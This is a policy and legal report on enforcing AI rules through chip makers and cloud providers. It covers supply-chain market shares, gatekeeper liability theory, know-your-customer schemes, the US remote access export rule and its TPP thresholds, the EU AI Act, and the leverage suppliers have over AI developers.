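# Enforcing AI Rules on Cloud and Chip Suppliers: Leverage, Penalties and Appeals

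## Who supplies computing power for AI, and why would a regulator place duties on them?

Training and running advanced AI models takes large amounts of processing power, or compute. Compute comes from specialized chips, often tens of thousands of them in one building, and only a few companies design, make, sell or rent out those chips. A government can therefore influence AI companies through these suppliers. It can require a chip seller or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power in its data centers over a network) to identify its customers, record what they use and refuse to serve some of them. US export controls already include rules of this kind. Several researchers have proposed similar rules for the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

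Governments must also enforce the duties they place on suppliers. A supplier earns money from the customers it must check, so a government needs a way to detect when the supplier neglects those checks, and a penalty large enough to deter it from doing so. Suppliers and customers also need a way to contest the government's mistakes. How hard this is depends first on who the suppliers are.

### From design to data center

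Nvidia, a US company, designs most AI chips. Its chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4%, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. AMD and Amazon design competing chips, and Broadcom works with Google on Google's chips. The size of Nvidia's lead depends on the measure, and the lead seems to be shrinking. The research firm DIGITIMES, which counts units instead of computing power, expects Nvidia to have 33.1% of AI accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) in 2027, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* (2026). JPMorgan put Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*.

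Nvidia outsources manufacturing to foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's processors and many of its rivals'. TSMC held 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). This market includes chips for phones and other products, so the figure is only a rough guide to TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing, which is probably higher.

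The next step is packaging, in which the manufacturer mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that quickly feed it data. SK Hynix of South Korea is Nvidia's main supplier of that memory. TSMC is the central company in packaging too. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's foundry share at 73% and attributes it partly to the tight supply of advanced packaging, according to UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026).

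Contract manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers, and the servers into racks. Foxconn of Taiwan is the largest of these manufacturers, but different companies handle different chip designs. UDN reports that Celestica is Google's core partner for complete racks. The Taiwanese firms Wistron and Wiwynn do much of the assembly for AMD's new system.

The racks go into data centers, where ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It found that Google held the most of any company, largely in chips of its own design.

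Amazon is the biggest cloud provider, with 26% of the market in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft had 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX had 3%, and the AI cloud specialist CoreWeave had 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). AI services make up only about a third of this market, so a ranking for AI alone could look different.

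The last link is the AI developer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term cloud contracts and mainly uses Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Its rival Anthropic leases Google's chips and also runs on Amazon's. Such developers matter more to regulators than their share of the hardware suggests. In May 2026 the world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the frontier developers used less than half of it.

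Some companies fill several of these roles at once, which complicates any plan to regulate one role through another. Google designs chips, owns data centers, rents out capacity and builds frontier models, so a regulator has no outside supplier through which to reach Google's own AI researchers. China also has a partly separate supply chain. Mediafax's *SUA au încercat să oprească avansul tehnologic al Chinei* (2026) cites IDC figures that put Nvidia's share of AI accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026 at 34% and Huawei's at 28%. Nvidia's shipments to China had fallen by 44% in a year.

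### Why hold a supplier responsible for its customers?

Lawyers have an established theory for rules of this type. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should impose liability on people who might have prevented misconduct they did not commit. He called a private party a "gatekeeper" if it can disrupt misconduct by withholding its cooperation. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a client's false accounts, which makes it hard for the client to raise money on them.

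The economic argument is that gatekeepers deter wrongdoing cheaply. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, explains that a state cannot make everyone obey by raising penalties, because some wrongdoers cannot pay and prison is expensive. The state has to catch more offenders instead, which is also expensive, and a bank or an employer may spot the misconduct earlier and for less money.

Kraakman did not think this justified gatekeeper liability everywhere. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces his four conditions, which in plainer words are:

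1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state could realistically impose on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else offers the same service.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The market shares above matter mostly for reliability. A customer that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all turn away will struggle to find tens of thousands of advanced chips, whereas a fraudster turned away by one accountant can usually find another. But customers can also use smugglers, shell companies and foreign clouds, so a refusal is less effective than it looks. The case for placing duties on cloud providers is fairly good on cost, since they already measure each customer's use for billing.

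Cloud providers' motives are more mixed. They spend heavily on security without any legal requirement, because clients demand it, but they have little commercial reason to turn away a paying customer. According to *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), US lawmakers and judges left online platforms almost free of liability for their users partly because they speculated that platforms already had enough incentive to police bad actors. The choice of gatekeepers is largely political, and banks have been treated more strictly than platforms. Huang points out that the US Supreme Court found Google not liable in 2023 for terrorist use of YouTube, while HSBC paid an $85 million fine for poor monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing.

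Kraakman also distinguished several roles an intermediary might play. In Zittrain's summary, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A chip seller can act as a bouncer at the sale but has much less influence afterwards. A cloud provider serves its customers continuously, so it could in principle act as a chaperone.

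### Four roles for compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for "compute providers", a term that covers both cloud providers and companies that run large data centers for their own use. They argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal.

As a *securer*, the provider protects AI models from theft, for instance by limiting who can access the servers that store a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model). Heim and colleagues think current protection is probably enough against opportunistic attackers, if customers also do their part, but not against skilled and persistent ones.

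As a *record keeper*, a provider stores information on how much compute each customer used and when. Investigators could then trace a harmful model to its developer after an incident. Providers already collect most of this information.

The provider acts as a *verifier* when it compares a customer's statements with its own measurements. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a set number of operations, and a customer says it is training several small models. The provider can estimate the operations by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's rated speed and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. Ten thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that rate, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. If the estimate for one run is far above what the customer declared, the provider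 can ask for an explanation or tell the regulator.

As an *enforcer*, a cloud provider withholds service. It could refuse to start a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or close the account of a developer whose license the government has denied. Heim and colleagues want to keep this role separate from verification because a provider may have to cut off a customer based on intelligence from the police, and a breach that the provider itself discovers may call for a milder response.

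Aviation rules give airlines a similar combination of tasks. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep records on passengers, check identities and deny boarding in specified cases. A compute provider has a more limited view of its customers than an airline, which can see whether a passenger holds a valid passport. Heim and colleagues think providers can likely use data they already have to tell large-scale training from running a finished model. Without access to the customer's code and data, though, providers cannot tell what material a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. A family of techniques called "confidential computing" might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but it still needed research when Heim and colleagues wrote. Providers' limited view also makes it hard for them to block one particular model, although they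 can easily close an account.

### The proposal for customer checks

The best-known duty is the know-your-customer check, developed by banks, which requires the supplier to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made the detailed case for applying it to compute, as Microsoft had already suggested. They noted that US export controls had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet, and US cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because they expected it to reduce US companies' market share and push China towards its own technology. They considered cloud access easier to control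 than chip exports because a provider can cap or end a rental at any time. Nobody can recall a chip or govern its use once it has left the country, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large system. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, which the government would revise as training methods improved. Providers would gather information on these customers, look for fraud, keep records and report those who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would need staff to run the scheme, and other countries would need to adopt similar rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of that department that runs export controls on civilian technology with military uses, has since included part of this idea in its remote access rule, in force since November 19, 2026.

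### Objections

The most obvious objection is that checks take staff and time, and Kraakman himself acknowledged that they create friction for innocent customers. A threshold keeps most of this burden away from small users. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They are less confident about the effects abroad. Foreign customers, especially public bodies, might avoid US providers, and AI work might move to countries with looser rules.

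Privacy seems a weaker objection at this scale, because the customers are companies and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals. Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection, because a provider can tell from usage records when a customer is training a large model and roughly how large it is, and may compete directly with that customer, as Google does with Anthropic. A duty to examine customers more closely gives such a provider a reason to learn more about its rivals.

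The remaining objection is about fairness. A gatekeeper has done nothing wrong itself, so the state owes it a justification for making it help enforce the law. One answer is to punish a supplier only for failing to take reasonable care, not for everything its customers do. Zittrain cites the argument that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, would make online intermediaries too cautious. Customers also have a fairness complaint, because a company with public duties gains power over other companies. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), warns that a poorly designed scheme will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority."

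### Two aims: export control and AI safety law

Governments might place duties on compute suppliers for two different purposes. Export control is meant to keep foreign rivals, above all China, from getting or using advanced chips. AI safety law is meant to make developers build and release models carefully, wherever they are based. Egan and Heim hoped that customer checks would serve both purposes.

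The gatekeeper argument is stronger for export control. US fines mostly can't reach a smuggler or a foreign military, so the supplier may be the only party the regulator can hold to account. The amounts involved are probably large. Nvidia attributes 2.2% of its revenue to Chinese customers in its accounts, but a DIGITIMES analyst quoted by UDN estimated that China accounted for 15 to 25% of Nvidia's data center business, including smuggled chips, Chinese-owned data centers abroad and remote rentals.

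A frontier developer, by contrast, is usually a large company with assets and a reputation to lose, and its home government can fine it directly. Here the supplier would mainly help by providing information. Regulators otherwise rely heavily on what developers report about themselves, which Heim and colleagues consider unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. But suppliers mostly cannot see the information regulators most need to enforce safety law, such as how a developer trained and tested its model. Export control officials mainly need to know who the customer is, where it is and how much computing power it gets, and a diligent supplier can usually find that out. Most enforcement against compute suppliers so far has served export control.

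## What must these suppliers do under the law as it stands?

Nearly all the binding duties on compute suppliers come from US export controls, and the most demanding are a few weeks old. The remote access rule requires companies that sell AI chips, or that run data centers outside the United States, to find out whether Chinese companies are using the computing power. When that use passes a set amount, the supplier needs a license from BIS. Suppliers must obey the rule now because it is an "interim final rule", but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

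The law requires much less of these suppliers outside export control. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud providers to check their customers, but it seems never to have finished the rule. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop and use AI systems.

### How Chinese companies came to rent chips they could not buy

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The wording did not expressly cover a data center in Malaysia, for example, that bought the chips itself and rented out their computing power to a Chinese company. Demand moved to neighboring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of US AI chips, and smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, according to National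 Law Review (2026).

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of model weights. The rule measured orders in total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. According to JD Supra, suppliers using the exemption still had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more. Industry and several US allies protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Suppliers then waited eighteen months for a replacement.

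The remote access rule formally rescinds the tiers, the control on model weights and most of the rest. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which applies US export law to certain chips made abroad with US technology, even after they are built into a foreign server. Without that rule, BIS would have a much weaker legal basis for controlling chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and that never pass through the United States.

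### When a supplier needs a license

The core of the new rule is section 744.24 of BIS's export regulations. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents it as a "logical extension" of the controls on shipping chips to Chinese companies. A supplier needs a license when all of the following are true:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology. (High-bandwidth memory sold separately falls outside this section.)
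2. They are going to a data center outside the United States, or are already in one and will change use.
3. That data center provides, or will provide, computing power to or for a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does.
4. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum over all the chips involved.
5. The supplier has "knowledge" of this, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability.

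BIS calls the embargoed countries Country Group D:5. National Law Review counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Belarus, Cambodia and Nicaragua. In the rest of this section, "restricted company" means a company from any of these countries or from Macau, though in practice the rule is about China.

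BIS decides applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions applies. The duty falls on whoever holds or controls the hardware, so it can bind a data center operator even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that US-headquartered operators are not exempt, so section 744.24 covers an American company's data center in Japan just as it covers a Japanese company's.

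The license requirement does depend on where the chips are. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms cover computing power rented from a facility inside the United States. A Chinese company therefore triggers the requirement by renting 1,000 H100s in Tokyo, but not by renting 10,000 in Virginia.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

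BIS calculates TPP by doubling a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and multiplying by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a figure that already includes the doubling, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It therefore takes 758 H100s, with a combined TPP of 12,000,656, to pass the threshold. National Law Review estimates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or 223 of its B300s, which would fill four or five of the racks in which Nvidia now sells them.

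An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between buildings. BIS adds up the computing power a restricted company gets across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data to work as one. A digital link between the sites is enough. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. Each site provides 6.33 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they provide 12.67 million, which requires a license.

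Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator has to count separate restricted customers together, such as two unrelated Chinese companies that rent 400 chips each. This may matter more to a large cloud provider than the exact threshold, because the provider could have dozens of small Chinese customers and no big one.

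The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier training example, 757 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. They would need a little over a year to reach 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has unusually powerful capabilities. The threshold is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let a customer buy each year without a license, although that rule counted chips shipped to a buyer, while the new threshold counts access given to restricted companies.

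### Checking the customer's customers

Egan and Heim had proposed that cloud providers check their own customers. The remote access rule also makes the chip seller review the cloud provider's checks. Before shipping to a foreign data center, a seller should obtain information about how that data center screens its customers, and should be able to give that information to BIS. The screening has to establish whether persons from Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers.

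The screening is wider than the license requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the accompanying note as extending "parent" to cover control as well as ownership. BIS says it worries that companies will restructure or spin off subsidiaries to get around the rule.

If a data center cannot answer a seller's questions, or refuses to, perhaps because its contracts promise customers confidentiality, BIS treats this as a warning sign. It then presumes that the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This presumption is probably the rule's most important enforcement device, because knowledge is normally the hardest element for a government to prove. A seller that asked no questions could once hope to benefit from its ignorance.

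The data center's direct customer may also be an intermediary. BIS applies the control where a supplier knows that an unrestricted customer is using the computing power to train AI models for a restricted company, to take part in such training, or to provide models to a restricted company. The last of these is so broad that it would seem to cover a Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Tokyo and sells a Chinese retailer access to its chatbot. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need new contract terms with their customers, who will in turn need new terms with their own customers.

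When a shipment needs no license, the seller must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will require one, and that whoever makes the change must apply for it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This notice will make it hard for operators to claim later that they did not know about the requirement.

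BIS also requires customer checks for some direct sales to China. The Federal Register lists the conditions BIS set in January 2026 for licensing certain chips for sale there. The Chinese recipient must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

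### Data centers that already have the chips

A data center may buy its chips lawfully when it has no restricted customers, then sign a Chinese customer two years later. BIS regulates the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips stay in the same racks with the same operator. The operator then needs a license before it provides more than 12 million TPP to that customer. In effect, it must keep track of how much computing power it provides to restricted companies, which most operators have probably never had to do.

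Existing arrangements get a short transition. A data center that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, if it wants to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. Much else about this provision is vague:

- BIS did not define "significant volume" here, though it presumably means the 12 million threshold.
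- WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift.
- The stated consequence of missing the deadline is that the data center will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to its next chip order than a penalty for its current one.

Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect on November 19 have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

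BIS can also act against particular companies before the threshold question is settled. The rule lets it send a company an "is-informed letter", a notice that it now needs a license for specified items, customers or destinations. A supplier that receives one can no longer argue that it lacked knowledge.

No license is necessary where a data center provides Chinese customers with computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", the kind of software that ranks products in an online shop or chooses the next video in a feed, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The company must have designed the system exclusively for this purpose and use it for nothing else, and the system cannot generate new content. Under this exemption, a Chinese video app could rank clips on 5,000 rented chips but could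 not generate clips on them. A data center may find this hard to verify, because providers have only a limited view of what their customers run. Chips that are good at ranking videos can also train language models, so a customer could switch tasks on the same chips.

### Licenses that depend on the country

Unlike Section 744.24, which depends on who uses the computing power, a separate part of the rule depends only on where the chips go. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. When deciding on applications, it will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with US enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. BIS also lists measures it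 might take against governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions.

If the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the supplier needs no destination license but must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports could become one of BIS's better sources on where chips are, at least for shipments to US companies. The exemption also gives American cloud providers an advantage in the five countries over local rivals, which have to wait for licenses, though the American providers still have to comply with section 744.24.

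Law firms disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a sixth country on this list. Holland & Knight describes the rule as expanding license requirements to Southeast Asia and the UAE, while BIS's summary and the other firms name only five countries. The requirement for the UAE is several years old. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* included the UAE among the countries subject to a chip license requirement under the 2023 rules, because it belonged to country group D:4.

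BIS moved the UAE to a more favorable country group in July 2026 but still requires a license for chips, except for approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists these recipients as UAE government agencies, the Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42 (initially for 270 days), and eight US companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* likewise advised that the upgrade did not by itself remove the license requirement for chips.

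Holland & Knight's description probably reflects a drafting problem. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* notes that the July text gave approved recipients a license-free path only for the less powerful of two categories of chip. For the most powerful chips, BIS relied on a statement in the preamble about what it would enforce. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule restores the older requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the UAE no longer belongs to any of them. BIS would therefore have had to name the UAE separately to keep a requirement it was already enforcing.

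### Foundries and packagers

The rule also addresses a third route to computing power, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and has a foreign foundry make it. Foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced logic chips were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this. If the designer or its ultimate parent is based in one of the listed countries, BIS generally must have approved or authorized the designer.

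A foundry also needs a license to ship the most advanced AI chips for a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized", whatever the destination. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt some designers with no link to China. Companies based in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" and must get individual approval. Foundries should find these checks easier to carry out than cloud providers do, because they have fewer customers and know them better.

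### The older section and its 50 percent test

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 control in section 744.23, which requires a license for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 destination. Most readers took this to mean chips delivered to such a company. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS states that the phrase also always covered chips that the company buys, directly or through others, and chips in a data center where it is the exclusive or primary remote user. BIS defines that as using more than 50 percent of the data center's total computing power.

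This older test has no minimum size, so the two sections cover different situations. The table below assumes a data center outside the United States, filled with H100s, and one Chinese customer.

| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Aggregate TPP provided | Share of the data center | License required under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 7% | Neither section |
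| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | Section 744.24 |
| 500 | 300 | 4.7 million | 60% | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it |
| 1,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 80% | Both |

The third row would have surprised many operators before November. BIS now advises companies in breach of the older section to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting their breach before BIS finds out, in return for a lower penalty. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and suppliers may object that they had no fair notice of this reading.

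In earlier guidance, issued on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that chips for restricted companies needed a license anywhere in the world, even though it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and so survived its suspension. But in the same guidance, BIS (2026) told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop ongoing use if they otherwise followed the regulations. An operator with a large Chinese tenant could reasonably have taken some comfort from that.

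Other BIS guidance had dealt with rentals more narrowly. BIS warned that supplying chips to a company that rents out computing power might need a license if the supplier knew that the renter would train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers could infer from this that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed.

### Did BIS have the power to do this?

For many years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The customer sends data and gets back results, and the chip stays where it is.

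The new rule mostly works around this position by attaching the license to the chip instead of the service. This approach seems fairly solid for new sales. Export law has long let BIS require a license for an ordinary item when the seller knows the buyer will put it to a dangerous use, and renting it to a Chinese AI company is arguably such a use.

BIS has a weaker legal case for controlling chips that are already installed. Nobody ships anything when an operator signs a new customer, so BIS has to argue that a transfer has taken place within a country. Its regulations define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, which supports BIS's case. An operator could answer that it remains the user of its own chips, and that a service BIS did not regard as an export for 17 years does not become a transfer because the customer is different. WilmerHale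 reads the rule as a claim by BIS to more power than it had used before under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and finds it unclear whether the Act supports all of that claim.

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the point by expressly letting BIS control remote access to items such as AI chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), and it then went to the Senate. It has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

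BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed the new power. BIS's support is some evidence of that, but agencies often ask for explicit authority even when they believe they already have some, because it makes them harder to sue. WilmerHale also thinks the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all. The announcement by BIS (2026) describes the rule, unusually, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

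### The gap inside the United States

The remote access rule does not cover customers of data centers on US soil, but the Commerce Department had tried to address them earlier. In January 2024 it proposed requiring US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep records on them. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal would have allowed the department to order providers to restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreign persons or countries.

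This was close to Egan and Heim's scheme, though the identity checks had no computing-power threshold and would have covered small customers as well. Two presidential orders supported the proposal. The first, which President Trump signed in January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, was the source of the duty to report training runs. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but the department does not appear to have finalized them either.

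US cloud providers still have to obey sanctions law and the Entity List, the BIS list of parties to whom controlled items may not be supplied without a license. Many also check customers for commercial reasons. But no general rule of the kind proposed in 2024 requires them to find out who is behind a foreign account that uses a US data center, or to report large training runs to the government. This is a strange gap if the aim is to limit what Chinese developers can train, since the United States has so much of the world's AI computing power. One defense is that the US government can more easily investigate or cut off a customer whose chips are on its own territory.

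### What the EU's AI Act asks of a compute supplier

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most developed law on AI safety, but it imposes almost no duties on a company that only supplies computing power. Article 2 lists the parties to whom the Act applies. The main ones are "providers", which develop an AI system or model (or have one developed) and put it on the market under their own name, and "deployers", which use AI systems professionally. The others are importers, distributors, manufacturers that put AI systems into their products, representatives of foreign providers, and people affected by AI systems. A company that rents out servers in Frankfurt is covered only if it also has one of these roles.

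Many suppliers also develop AI models or offer other companies' AI systems. Microsoft and Google develop their own models, and a cloud provider that offers other companies' AI systems in an online store may count as a distributor. Any duties they have as developers or distributors come from those activities, not from supplying chips.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the computing resources it used. No provision requires the cloud provider to confirm the figure, so nobody fills the verifier role that Heim and colleagues proposed.

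Article 55 also requires developers of these models to secure both the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer that rents its computing power doesn't own that infrastructure, so it has to obtain the necessary protection by contract. It remains answerable to the Commission if the data center's security is inadequate.

Article 25 comes closest to binding a supplier directly. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The developer of such a system and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs in order to comply. Cloud computing could be a "service" in this sense, though the recitals seem to be aimed at suppliers of software and model development. Even if it is, a cloud supplier would only have to help its customer. It would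 not have to identify the customer to a regulator, monitor what the customer trains, or cut off the customer's access.

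## Why can suppliers make their customers comply, and when can they not?

A duty placed on a supplier changes an AI developer's behavior only if the developer would rather comply than lose the supplier. A small company that rents all its chips from one cloud provider would usually rather comply. The largest developers are harder to pressure because they buy from several providers, and each provider would also lose a lot of income by cutting them off.

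### What gives a supplier power

Suppliers' power over customers probably depends most on scarcity, because a customer fears losing its chips when it can't easily get others. Recent prices suggest that many customers can't. In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China, where US export controls bar its direct sale, compared with roughly $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. But a customer that is refused chips can still find some if it will pay almost five times as much. Suppliers would lose more of their power if production caught up with demand, or if chips from Google, AMD or Huawei became easy substitutes for Nvidia's.

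Even if chips were plentiful, customers would have few places to rent them in bulk. But this helps a regulator only if the largest cloud providers all refuse the same customers. Amazon has no general duty to turn away a company that Microsoft has dropped, and may want the business.

Moving to another provider is also slow and expensive. A developer has to copy its data, adapt its software (especially if the new provider uses a different kind of chip) and find enough free capacity. Some developers have also promised their providers minimum payments for years, so they could be paying twice if they left. A developer can make a move faster and less expensive by keeping copies of its data elsewhere and running part of its work on a second provider from the start.

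A supplier also needs the legal right to stop service. Amazon's contract with the social network Parler let Amazon suspend service "immediately upon notice" if Parler broke its terms, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021). Large customers can negotiate such clauses away. In 2021 Israel awarded Amazon and Google a government cloud contract called Nimbus. According to leaked documents described in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the contract forbids the companies from cutting Israel off, even if their own policies change. The Jerusalem Post also reports that they can't suspend access when Israel violates their terms of use.

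Finally, the supplier must be physically able to cut access. A cloud provider can disable an account remotely, but it can only cut access to its own machines. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. Researchers have proposed chips that would stop working without a valid license, which would give chip makers some control after a sale. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) counts this kind of enforcement among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful.

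### When a customer complies

A customer can weigh all of this in one comparison. It complies when

C < p × L

where C is the cost of complying, L is the loss it would suffer without the supplier, and p is the chance that the supplier will act. L is made up of the revenue lost while services are down, the cost of migrating, and the cost of releasing the next model late. Scarce chips, few alternatives and difficult migration all raise L. Contract terms and technical access affect p, because nobody fears a supplier that has no right or no means to cut them off.

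Strictly speaking, p is the *extra* risk that comes from disobeying, because a customer that expects to lose its supplier whatever it does has no reason to comply.

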